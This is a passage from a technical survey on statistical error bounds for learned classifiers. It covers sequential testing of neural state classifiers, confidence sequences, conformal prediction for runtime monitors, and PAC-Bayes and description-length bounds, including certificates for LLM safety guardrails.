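Phan and colleagues report only how many states each test used, always as a multiple of 100. Rounding the formula's results up to the next multiple of 100 reproduces those figures and shows how many errors each network must have made.

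| Errors made | States needed by the formula | Reported | Classifier and system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,291 | 2,300 | sigmoid network, pendulum |
| 1 | 2,638 | 2,700 | decision tree, cruise control |
| 2 | 2,984 | 3,000 | sigmoid network, cruise control |
| 6 | 4,370 | 4,400 | sigmoid network, quadcopter |
| 10 | 5,757 | 5,800 | sigmoid network, neuron |
| 38 | 15,459 | 15,500 | ReLU network, pendulum |

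A bad network fails quickly. Seven errors among the first 135 states push R above 99, and the analyst can stop labelling there.

The test passes a network only when R is at most 1/99. Any sequence of right and wrong answers that ends in a pass is therefore at most 1/99 as probable for a network with a 0.4% error rate as for one with a 0.2% error rate. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the worse network's chance of passing is at most 1/99 of the better one's, and so at most 1.01%. The bound is 0.01 percentage points above 1% because Wald's thresholds are slightly loose. A network with an error rate above 0.4% has an even smaller chance of passing.

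A test with a fixed sample size and the same two error probabilities would need about 15,800 states and would pass a network that made at most 45 errors on them. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs on average about 7,300 states for a network with a 0.2% error rate and about 5,800 for one with a 0.4% error rate. Its advantage nearly disappears only for networks with error rates about midway between these, for which it needs about 15,000 states on average.

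### The results of 48 tests

Phan and colleagues tested six classifiers for each of four systems, running two tests on each classifier, 48 in all. One test checked that accuracy was at least 99.7%, and the other that false negatives made up at most 0.2% of all states, again with a half-width of 0.001. They left out the helicopter and the engine, whose networks were clearly below the requirement after 20,000 training states. Each cell below gives the accuracy result, then the false-negative result, with the number of states used.

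| Classifier | Neuron | Pendulum | Quadcopter | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid network | ✓ 5,800 / ✓ 2,900 | ✓ 2,300 / ✓ 2,300 | ✓ 4,400 / ✓ 2,300 | ✓ 3,000 / ✓ 2,300 |
| ReLU network | ✗ 3,600 / ✗ 8,600 | ✓ 15,500 / ✓ 4,000 | ✗ 1,400 / ✓ 7,300 | ✓ 3,000 / ✓ 2,300 |
| Shallow network | ✗ 700 / ✗ 1,000 | ✗ 2,900 / ✓ 2,300 | ✗ 1,500 / ✓ 3,400 | ✗ 3,600 / ✓ 2,300 |
| Support vector machine | ✗ 400 / ✗ 600 | ✗ 6,600 / ✓ 2,300 | ✗ 200 / ✗ 5,300 | ✗ 3,400 / ✓ 2,300 |
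| Decision tree | ✗ 1,700 / ✗ 3,300 | ✗ 6,300 / ✓ 15,000 | ✗ 800 / ✗ 1,100 | ✓ 2,700 / ✓ 2,900 |
| Nearest neighbour | ✗ 300 / ✗ 300 | ✗ 28,500 / ✓ 2,900 | ✗ 1,000 / ✗ 1,300 | ✗ 3,400 / ✗ 2,300 |

Only the sigmoid network passed all its tests. Of the 48 tests, 22 passed, and only three of the 48 needed more than 10,000 states. In those three, the true error rate is probably in or near the gap. That expectation does not always hold, since the nearest-neighbour rule on the pendulum took 28,500 states to fail but had an error rate of 0.49% on the ordinary test set.

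The table's entry for the nearest-neighbour rule on cruise control looks odd. It shows a failure on false negatives after 2,300 states, exactly the number needed to pass with no false negatives. The same rule had only 0.11% false negatives on the separate test set of 10,000 states, so the failure mark may be a misprint.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass at "99.7%" rules out, with 99% confidence, only an accuracy of 99.6% or less, because the 1% error chance applies only outside the indifference region. Inside that region, either verdict can occur with sizeable probability. By Wald's approximation, a network with a true accuracy of 99.65%, which breaks the requirement, passes about 7% of the time, and one at exactly 99.7% passes about 37% of the time. An acceptable network with a true accuracy of 99.75% fails about 14% of the time.

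The confidence intervals that Phan and colleagues computed separately show the same slack. On 10,000 test states, the sigmoid network for the quadcopter had an accuracy of 99.82%, with a 99% confidence interval from 99.67% to 99.92%. The interval extends below 99.7%, so it does not establish the requirement, yet the network passed the sequential test after 4,400 states. These results are consistent because the two procedures test different claims. An engineer who needs the true accuracy to be above 99.7% should move the gap so that it starts at 99.7% and the good hypothesis starts at, say, 99.9%.

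The 1% also applies to each test separately. Over 48 tests, the chance that at least one verdict is wrong could be as high as 48%, and over the eight tests that the sigmoid network passed, it could be about 8%. Phan and colleagues do not correct for this. The same issue arises whenever analysts test many classifiers on the same data.

The false-negative test also bounds the joint false-negative probability, not the miss rate. Phan and colleagues drew equal numbers of safe and unsafe states for these tests, so a pass establishes a joint rate below 0.3% and therefore a miss rate below 0.6%. If only 2% of the sampled states had been unsafe, the same pass would have allowed a miss rate of up to 15%.

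### Bounds that stay valid at every sample size

An analyst can check Wald's test after every state, but it returns only a pass or fail on a criterion fixed beforehand, not an error bound. Some analysts may prefer to watch a bound shrink and stop when it is small enough.

An ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is not valid if a team keeps testing until the bound is low enough. Suppose a network has a true error rate of 1%, and the team tests it until the 95% bound drops below 1%. This can first happen after 299 states with no errors, which has a probability of 4.95%, just within δ = 5%. If an error occurs, the team can continue to 473 states, where one error is permitted, then to 628 with two and 773 with three. The probability of having obtained a false bound by each of these points is 7.6%, 9.3% and 10.7%. If the team never stops testing, it will eventually obtain a false bound with probability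 1.

An anytime-valid bound, or confidence sequence, repairs this. It is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, one for each sample size, with the property that

Pr( err(c) ≤ Uₙ for every n at once ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that requiring all the bounds to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ is equivalent to requiring the same guarantee for the single bound at which an analyst stops, even if the analyst decides when to stop by looking at the data. If all the bounds hold, so does the one at which the analyst stops. Conversely, an adversary could stop at the first false bound, so if the guarantee holds for every stopping rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ no bound is false.

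The simplest construction splits δ over all possible sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies it to claims about the inner workings of neural networks, gives the n-th check the share δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the true rate within

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) )

of the empirical rate, at every n simultaneously. At δ = 5% and n = 10,000 the margin is 3.4 percentage points, against 1.4 for a single check planned in advance. Both are useless for a classifier with an error rate near 0.1%, the usual trouble with Hoeffding's inequality when errors are rare.

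A better construction treats evidence as winnings from a bet. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, explain the principle. An analyst starts with a capital of 1 and bets, observation by observation, against a hypothesis, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true. The capital then has no tendency to grow, and Ville's inequality says that

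Pr( the capital ever reaches 1/δ ) ≤ δ.

If the capital does reach 1/δ, the analyst rejects the hypothesis, regardless of when or why the betting stopped. Wald's likelihood ratio R is a special case. Its inverse, 1/R, is the capital of someone betting against an error rate of 0.4%, and Ville's inequality gives the same 1.01% as before.

To obtain a bound, the analyst places such bets against every possible error rate at once and keeps the rates that the bets have not yet ruled out. Each bet needs an alternative rate, and a common choice is to spread the stake over all rates according to the Jeffreys prior. The prior affects how fast the bound shrinks but not whether it is valid, unlike in Bayesian bounds that use the same prior. With no errors and δ = 5%, the bound reaches 1% after 680 states, compared with 299 for a fixed test, so being able to stop at any time requires a little more than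 twice as many labels in this case.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this confidence sequence in *ProCerDCL* to check neural network compilers. A compiler rewrites a trained model to run faster, and small changes in rounding can alter the model's answers. Here the classifier is the compiled model, the oracle is the original, and an error is a disagreement between their labels. For a given input, they run both models on random perturbations of it and update lower and upper bounds on the disagreement rate. They accept the compiled model when the upper bound falls to the limit θ, and reject it when the lower bound rises above θ plus a margin. If neither happens within a preset number of samples, they return no verdict.

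That third outcome strengthens what a pass guarantees. In Wald's test, a true rate inside the gap can lead to either answer without counting as a mistake. Li and colleagues count both answers as mistakes there, so an acceptance means the rate is at most θ, up to the stated failure probability. Across 840 combinations of input and compiler, with a limit of 0.1%, they accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. The median check took 13,312 samples. A fixed test at 99% confidence needs 4,603, but it passes only if it finds no errors.

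Li and colleagues also tried the method on a documented compiler fault that replaced one way of interpolating between pixels with a cruder one. The faulty version changed 0.52% of the answers on clean test images. The method rejected it on all 30 inputs they examined, after a median of about 1,000 samples, and accepted the repaired version on all 30. To measure the saving in samples, they searched for the largest perturbation at which a compiled model's answers stay stable. The confidence sequence needed 9% to 14% fewer samples than Clopper–Pearson intervals corrected for repeated checks. An older method, PROVERO, needed about four times as many, even though its guarantee is weaker because it always returns a yes or a no.

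Cao and colleagues use the betting idea after deployment. Their monitor tracks a learned safety score that should not rise on average while a robot moves, and it raises an alarm when enough evidence accumulates that the score is rising on average. The chance of a false alarm in one run stays below the chosen level however long the run lasts. An alarm shows that the certificate no longer fits the observed motion, but it does not predict a crash.

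### Prediction sets for individual states

All the bounds so far describe a classifier's average performance, but using a monitor on a moving car requires knowing whether to trust its prediction for the current state. *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, by Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, extends Neural State Classification to address this question using conformal prediction, a method that attaches a set of plausible labels to each prediction.

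Cairoli and colleagues set out the procedure in their tutorial. The engineer trains the network and keeps back n labelled states, the calibration set. For each of them, the engineer computes a score, which is 1 minus the likelihood that the network gave to the correct label. A confident correct prediction has a score near 0 and a confident mistake a score near 1. The calibration scores show how wrong the network tends to be, and the engineer takes a high quantile of them:

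q = the ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new state, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose there are 999 calibration states, ε is 5% and the 950th smallest score, q, is 0.62. The network gives a new state a likelihood of 0.97 for "unsafe" and 0.03 for "safe". The scores are 0.03 and 0.97, and only the first is below q, so the prediction set is {unsafe}. For a second state, the likelihoods are 0.55 and 0.45. Both scores are below q, so the set contains both labels and the prediction is ambiguous. With a more accurate network, q might be 0.30, and a state with these likelihoods would get an empty set because neither label fits well enough.

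The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee requires no assumption about the network and only a weak one about the data, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration states and the new state is equally likely. The new state's score is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. In the example, it ranks among the lowest 950 of 1,000 with probability 95%, and is then no larger than q.

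This guarantee has an ε but no δ because its probability is taken over the calibration set and the new state together, whereas a test-set bound treats the randomness of the sample and of the new state separately. For a particular calibration set, the coverage may be above or below 95%. The typical deviation is about 0.24 percentage points with 8,500 calibration states and about 2 points with 100.

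A more serious limitation is that the coverage is an average over states. If unsafe states make up 5% of the inputs, a method that always covers the safe states and never covers the unsafe ones has 95% coverage but is useless as a monitor. For such unbalanced data, Cairoli and colleagues recommend a variant that compares each candidate label only with calibration states that have that label. Coverage then holds for safe and unsafe states separately, as groups. This variant needs at least 19 labelled unsafe states for ε = 5% before the prediction set can exclude the label "unsafe". Even then, coverage is not guaranteed for a single state, or for a small region of the state space where the network happens to be poor.

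The same method works when the output is a number. A monitor can predict the margin by which a trajectory will clear an obstacle, and the calibration scores are the distances between predicted and true margins. The interval is the prediction plus or minus q. It has the same width everywhere, so engineers often divide each score by an estimate of the state's difficulty, which gives narrow intervals in easy regions and wide ones in hard regions. Systems with random behaviour especially need such monitors, because checking a single state by statistical model checking would mean simulating many trajectories while the system runs (Cairoli, 2025).

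### Rejecting doubtful predictions

A monitor can also use the calibration scores to decide when to hand a state to a slower check or a fail-safe controller. For each label, the engineer computes a p-value, roughly the share of calibration scores that exceed the new state's score for that label. Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, and it is low when the state looks unlike anything in the calibration set. Confidence is 1 minus the p-value of the other label, and it is low when the other label is also plausible. If 30 of 999 calibration scores exceed the score of the predicted label and 12 exceed that of the other, confidence is about 99% but credibility is about 3%, which is a warning sign. The engineer then trains a linear classifier to learn which combinations of credibility and confidence signal an error, using calibration states for which the engineer knows whether the network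 was right.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, tested this on six systems under harder conditions, where the monitor receives only noisy measurements of some variables. For a helicopter model with 28 variables, it receives only the altitude. One network reconstructs the recent sequence of full states from the measurements, and a second predicts whether that sequence leads to an unsafe state. They used 50,000 sequences for training, 8,500 for calibration and 10,000 for testing.

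On the helicopter, the combined network classified 99.84% of the test cases correctly. It made 16 errors, 8 of them false negatives. The rejection rule flagged all 16 while rejecting 4.03% of all predictions. For a target of 95%, the prediction sets contained the true label in 94.97% of cases.

The network is right 99.84% of the time, but its prediction sets contain the true label only 95% of the time. Cairoli and colleagues also report that 94.97% of the sets contained exactly one label, the same percentage as the coverage. This can only happen if q is below 0.5, so no set contains both labels and the remaining 5.03% are empty. Every set with one label was therefore correct, and all 16 errors were among the 503 or so empty sets. Because the network is so accurate, a 95% target forces the method to return an empty set for the least certain 5% of states. The coverage figure is therefore a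 poor measure of how often the network is wrong, and a target of 99.9% would have been closer to its real performance.

A test-set bound can guarantee a maximum error rate among accepted predictions, since the rejection rule was fixed before the test. Conformal prediction does not provide this guarantee. Of the 10,000 test predictions, 403 were rejected and the other 9,597 contained no errors, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate of accepted predictions is about 0.031%. Without rejection, there were 16 errors in 10,000 predictions, and the bound is about 0.24%. Rejection makes the bound nearly eight times lower, but the engineer has to find another way to handle about one state in 25.

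The method performed worst on the pendulum. The monitor received only a noisy measurement of the pendulum's energy, and the network's accuracy was 98.42%. The rejection rule caught 91% of the errors while rejecting 10% of all predictions, but it missed 10 of the 91 false negatives. A variant that did not reconstruct the states had to reject 27% of predictions.

Classifying a sequence took less than a microsecond, but computing its confidence and credibility took between 0.3 and 2 milliseconds. That time grew with the size of the calibration set, so although a larger set makes coverage steadier, it also slows the monitor.

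Cairoli and colleagues then labelled some of the rejected sequences and added them to the training and calibration sets. Coverage on the helicopter rose to 97.69% and the rejection rate fell to 2.73%. But the theoretical guarantee no longer applied, because the calibration set now contained more hard cases than the test set, which made the two sets non-exchangeable.

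## Error bounds from the training data

All the bounds so far need labelled inputs that the classifier was not trained on. When every label takes solver time or an expert's attention, an engineer would rather train on all of them and still have a guarantee. A training-set bound allows this by adding a penalty for the classifier's complexity to its error rate on the training data. For large neural networks, this penalty was long so big that the bounds were vacuous, meaning too weak to be informative. Some recent bounds are informative, but a modest test set usually gives a better one.

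### Why training error alone proves nothing

The test-set argument fails on training data because the learning algorithm used the labels to choose the classifier, as with the lookup table that memorised them. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all have a true error rate of 2%. Each has only a 0.24% chance of making no errors on 299 random inputs, but on average two or three of the 1,000 will make none. An algorithm that minimises training error picks one of those, and the test-set formula then gives an upper bound of 1% on an error rate that is actually 2%.

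### Charging for the number of candidates

The repair is to make the bound hold for every classifier the algorithm could have picked. Suppose the engineer lists M classifiers before seeing any data and computes a test-set bound for each on the training set, with failure probability δ/M instead of δ. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the M bounds is false is at most M × δ/M = δ. With confidence 1 − δ they all hold together, so the bound for the chosen classifier holds too, however the algorithm chose it. If that classifier makes k errors on n training inputs,

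ε = Beta⁻¹( 1 − δ/M ; k + 1, n − k ),

and if it makes none,

ε = 1 − (δ/M)^(1/n) ≈ ( ln M + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 986 error-free training inputs when the classifier is chosen from 1,000 candidates, compared with 299 when it is fixed in advance. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, give the Hoeffding version, in which the margin is √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ) for M candidates, n inputs and confidence 1 − δ. They note that M drops out when the sample was not used in training, leaving a test-set bound.

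Even neural networks of a given shape form a finite list, because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. A network of the three-input shape used for cruise control has 271 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, they take 8,672 bits, so there are at most 2^8,672 such networks. The table shows how the 95% bound for a classifier that makes no errors on 20,000 training inputs depends on the number of bits needed to pick that classifier from the list.

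| Bits needed to identify the classifier | Bound with no training errors |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed in advance) | 0.015% |
| 10 (about 1,000 candidates) | 0.050% |
| 80 | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% |
| 8,672 (the small network) | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

### Charging by description length

The engineer doesn't have to divide δ equally. Suppose a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, gives each classifier c a string of |c| bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the numbers 2^(−|c|) add up to at most 1. The engineer can therefore give each classifier the share δ × 2^(−|c|), and the union bound works as before. With no training errors,

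ε ≈ ( |c| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

A classifier with a short description gets a low error bound even if the same code also covers networks that take millions of bits to describe. For a target error of 1%, each extra bit requires about 69 more training inputs. The description needs to include only what the algorithm learned from the data, because anything fixed beforehand, such as the network's architecture or its random starting weights, is part of the decoder and adds no bits.

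### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound

Counting classifiers gives no useful bound when the class is infinite, as with all straight lines that could separate safe from unsafe states. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class can label a finite set of inputs, and this number is finite even when the class is infinite. The VC dimension v of a class is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Rules that call a state unsafe when one measurement exceeds a threshold have v = 1, because they can give a single state either label but cannot call the lower of two readings unsafe and the higher one safe. Linear classifiers on 29 variables have v = 30.

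A common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over i.i.d. samples of size n, every classifier c in the class satisfies

err(c) ≤ k/n + √( (8/n) × ( v × ln(2en/v) + ln(4/δ) ) ),

where k is the number of training errors c makes and e is 2.718. The term v × ln(2en/v) limits the logarithm of the number of label patterns on 2n inputs, so it plays the part of ln M. With 20,000 training inputs and δ = 5%, the square root adds 8 percentage points for the threshold rule and 32 for the linear classifier on 29 variables. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this form is wasteful when errors are rare. It also assumes nothing about the distribution, so it has to cover the worst one.

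### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name for guarantees with both a δ and an ε. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the list of classifiers with two probability distributions over them. The prior P must not depend on the data used for the bound. The posterior Q may depend on it in any way. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, state the standard version, due to Langford and Seeger and sharpened by Maurer. For n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

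KL( q̂ ‖ q ) ≤ ( KL( Q ‖ P ) + ln( 2√n / δ ) ) / n.

Here q̂ is the average training error rate of classifiers drawn from Q, and q is their average true error rate. The left side measures the gap between q̂ and q as in the binary-KL bound, and ε is the largest q that satisfies the inequality. KL( Q ‖ P ) is the average of ln( Q(c)/P(c) ) over classifiers c drawn from Q, and it measures how far the engineer moved from the prior after seeing the data. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier c, this term is ln( 1/P(c) ), which equals the description-length term |c| × ln 2 when P(c) = 2^(−|c|).

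When Q is spread out, the guarantee covers a randomised classifier. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, stress that the system must then draw new parameters for every input, which few deployed monitors do.

The prior P limits how good the bound can be. If P gives total probability w to classifiers that make no training errors, and Q is P restricted to them, then KL( Q ‖ P ) = ln(1/w). With 60,000 training inputs, a 1% error bound at 95% confidence requires w to be at least about 10^−258. If each of 1,000 weights had to land in the right tenth of its range, w would be 10^−1,000, which is far too small. More generally, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its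 probability over levels of training error.

Many researchers therefore train the prior on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that the posterior then barely moves from the prior, and that the result closely matches the bound from using the second part as a test set. They call the procedure "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". García-Pérez and colleagues avoid it for the same reason, but acknowledge that without it the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from a train-test split.

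### Why the bounds were vacuous for large networks

A large network can fit the training data perfectly even if the labels of a two-class problem are coin tosses. Its training error is then zero, but its true error rate is 50%. A bound that uses only the training error, the sample size and the class of networks has the same value when a network fits real labels perfectly, so it can never fall below 50% for such a class. The VC bound is of this type, and for ReLU networks its margin grows roughly as depth × width / √n. For a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons and the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST, that is about 21, or 2,100%, before constants.

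Some error bounds depend on quantities computed from the trained weights, such as their distance from the random starting point. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes and found that these quantities grow with the number of training examples, n. The test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43, while two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the training set thus cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60%. This happened with small training batches; the bounds behaved better with larger ones.

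### How uniform convergence can fail

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the method that these bounds share. Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error is close to the true error for every classifier in a class at once. They construct a case in which the method fails even when the class contains only the classifiers that the learning algorithm produces on typical datasets.

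Each input consists of a short signal that reveals the label, +1 or −1, and random noise in a very large number of dimensions D, scaled so that its squared length is about 32. After a single gradient step, the learner's weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, so it contains all the training noise as well as the signal. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label, and the noise adds almost nothing because it is nearly perpendicular to the training noise, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the weights already contain that input's noise, which adds about 32 and brings the score to about 36.

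If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training input, with the signal and label unchanged, the classifier gets every input wrong, because the signal still contributes 4 but the stored noise contributes −32. Since the noise is symmetric around zero, the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of possible datasets, but on the rest it must hold for all classifiers at once. If δ is at most a quarter, there is some dataset for which the bound must hold on both the dataset and its reversal. The classifier trained on the first has a true error rate near 0% but an error rate of 100% on the second, so the bound must allow a gap close to 100% between true error and error on a dataset.

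The paper shows the same behaviour in a trained network. A two-layer network with 100,000 neurons learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. It did this well, but it misclassified every point of a dataset made by moving each training point to the other sphere and changing its label.

The result concerns two-sided convergence, where the training error may be neither much lower nor much higher than the true error, but an upper bound on the true error requires only that the training error not be much lower. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that nobody has an easy way to make the existing tools one-sided, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples too. The result also doesn't apply to networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, or to test-set bounds, which consider only one classifier. In the linear example,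 deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a good bound. That bound doesn't carry over to the original classifier, but an engineer can still use it by deploying the simplified classifier instead.

### Compressed language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used the description-length bound in this way in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They counted whole documents as the independent samples because tokens within a document depend on one another.

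Two restrictions on training keep the description of the trained network short. The first is LoRA, which freezes a network's weights and adds to selected weight matrices a product of two thin trainable matrices. The second lets those thin matrices vary only within a small random subspace. The random starting weights and the subspace are fixed in advance, so the description needs to include only a short vector of coordinates and a few settings.

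For the compressed version of the 124-million-parameter model, the bound on the error rate of the top guess was 96.41%, where random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The bound on the chance that the right token is missing from the top 100 guesses was 58.34%. For an ordinarily trained GPT-2, both bounds were 100%. With 849 million parameters the first bound was 96.51%, so it barely grew with the size of the network. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining, and they matter more as a step in the history of the subject than as a practical guarantee. The compressed model needed 10.53 bits per token to encode held-out text, against 4.35 for the ordinary one, and it often produced ungrammatical sentences.

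### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply the idea to guardrails, where it is more likely to work. A guardrail such as Llama Guard already recognises most unsafe text, so adapting it to a new policy takes only a small change. Because the original guardrail is fixed before the new data arrive, the bound counts only the bits needed to describe that change. They adapted five guardrails, Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion, to four labelled datasets.

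Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning gave vacuous bounds in every case. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, the changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, far too many even for 300,567 examples. The paper's own variant, LoRA-GT, learns between one and four numbers per layer, which scale fixed random directions. It rounds each number to a few bits and stores one scale factor for the whole network. The larger Llama Guard has 32 layers, so with one 2-bit number per layer, the numbers take 64 bits and the scale factor 16, for a total of 80. Storing a separate scale factor for every layer would raise the total to 576 bits.

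Their bound ε is the largest rate that satisfies

KL( k/n ‖ ε ) ≤ ( L × ln 2 + ln( (2 + √(2n)) / δ ) ) / n,

where k is the number of training errors, n the number of training examples, and L the length of the description plus a short code that marks where it ends:

L = |c| + ⌊log₂ |c|⌋ + 2 × ⌊log₂( ⌊log₂ |c|⌋ + 1 )⌋ + 1,

with ⌊ ⌋ meaning rounding down. For |c| = 80, L = 80 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 91 bits, which makes a charge of 63.1. With n = 792 and δ = 5%, the second term is 6.7. The sum divided by 792 is 0.0881. If the adapted guardrail makes no errors on the 792 examples, the left side is −ln(1 − ε), so

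ε = 1 − exp(−0.0881) = 8.4%.

A test set of 792 fresh examples with no errors gives an error bound of 0.38%. The 792 training examples give a bound of 8.4%, the same as 34 fresh error-free examples would give. The true training-set bound is slightly higher than 8.4%, because the full description also includes a random seed and a few bits that record which settings the engineer chose.

Real guardrails make errors, so their bounds are higher. The table gives the range over the five guardrails. The test errors are those of the rounded versions on separate data.

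| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound for LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are close to the measured error, but the compressed guardrails have error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the ordinary ones. Most of that increase comes from learning so few parameters, and little comes from rounding them.

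The drawback of training-set bounds is clearer on the small datasets. On Egida, the compressed version of the smallest Qwen3Guard has a training-set bound of 36.7%. It made 33 errors on the 196 test examples, which alone give a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 22%. The ordinary LoRA version made 17 errors on the same examples. Its test-set bound is about 15%, even after dividing δ among the six LoRA settings from which Lamb and colleagues picked the best. An engineer with those 196 extra labels would deploy the ordinary LoRA version, which is more accurate and has the stronger guarantee.

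The certificate also requires that the original guardrail did not learn from the examples used to compute the bound. Users cannot fully check this. Lamb and colleagues are not aware that any of the four datasets was in the guardrails' training data, but they did not build the guardrails. If one of the datasets was included, the part of the model that takes no bits to encode would already contain information about the sample, and the bound could be false.

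### When a training-set bound is worth having

Training-set bounds are most useful when labels are scarce. Langford pointed out in 2002 that some learning problems have a threshold at which a few extra examples make the classifier much more accurate, and that holding out a test set may remove exactly those examples from training. Lamb and colleagues measured the trade-off by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of their data. With very small held-out fractions, the training-set bound was lower by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test-set bound was lower once they held out about 10% of either dataset, or 1% of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within 3 points of each other. With 792 examples, 10% is 79 labels, so the training-set bound is lower only for a narrow range of test-set sizes.

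Kim and colleagues work with even less data. They average several networks that other people have already trained and learn only the averaging weights, so the number of learned quantities depends on how many networks they merge and not on how large those are. With as few as 100 examples, they obtained non-vacuous guarantees for models as large as Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. A non-vacuous guarantee can still be weak, though. Suppose an engineer merges ten networks, stores each averaging weight in 4 bits and sees no errors on the 100 examples. The weights take 40 bits in total, which gives an error bound of 26%. Holding out 20 of the 100 examples and seeing no errors on them gives a bound of 14%, provided that the other 80 are enough to learn the weights.

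The shortage of labels is often less severe in reachability problems, because an engineer can get more by running the solver for longer. It is harder to collect more human judgements about whether a text breaks a new policy.

Training-set bounds also help engineers choose among many models. Such a bound holds for all the classifiers in its code at once, so an engineer can compare them on the same data and pick any of them, whereas picking the best of many on a test set invalidates an uncorrected test-set bound. Recording a choice among 1,000 settings adds only 10 bits to the code length. Lamb and colleagues compared two ways to choose among nine versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard. Choosing the lowest training-set bound gave an average test error of 21.7% over the four datasets, and choosing the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data gave 20.9%. But on Egida, the first method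 chose a version with a bound of 39.4%, and the second chose one with a bound of 56.8%.

### Combining training and test data

*Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) describes two ways to use a training-set bound and a test-set bound together. The simpler one gives each bound half of δ and reports the lower of the two. If the training-set bound is vacuous, the penalty is small, since halving δ raises the test-set bound by about 23% when the test set is error-free. But the result can never be lower than both original bounds.

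The second rule can be. For each candidate error rate p, the engineer finds the smallest δ at which the test-set bound would exclude p, and the smallest δ at which the training-set bound would. The rule excludes p when the product of these two numbers is at most t, where

t × (1 − ln t) = δ.

For δ = 5%, t is 0.0087. Suppose an engineer picks one of 1,000 candidate classifiers because it makes no errors on 1,000 training states, and it then makes none on 300 fresh states. The training bound and the fresh-sample bound each give an upper bound of 0.99% on its error rate. Taking the lower of the two, with δ halved for each, gives 1.05%, and the product rule gives 0.89%.

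When the training-set bound is vacuous and the classifier makes no errors on the test set, the product rule gives a combined bound 58% higher than the test-set bound alone. Langford describes the combined bound as never much worse than the better of the two, which understates the difference in this case. For a large network, the engineer expects the training-set bound to be vacuous, so the test-set bound alone is the better choice, but the engineer has to decide this before seeing the results.

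Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, avoid the complexity charge and still train the deployed network on every label. They split the data into five parts, or folds, and train one network on each set of four folds and a final network on all five. The final network errs only where a fold network errs or where the two disagree, so

error of final network ≤ error of fold network + rate of disagreement.

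The fifth fold bounds the first term, since the fold network was not trained on it. The second term needs fresh inputs but no labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this method certified an error rate of 12.4% for an unmodified image network. Göring and colleagues bound the fold network's error indirectly, through a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the network's internal representation, because they also want to understand why the network performs well. An engineer who only needs a bound can count the fold network's errors directly, which never gives a higher bound.

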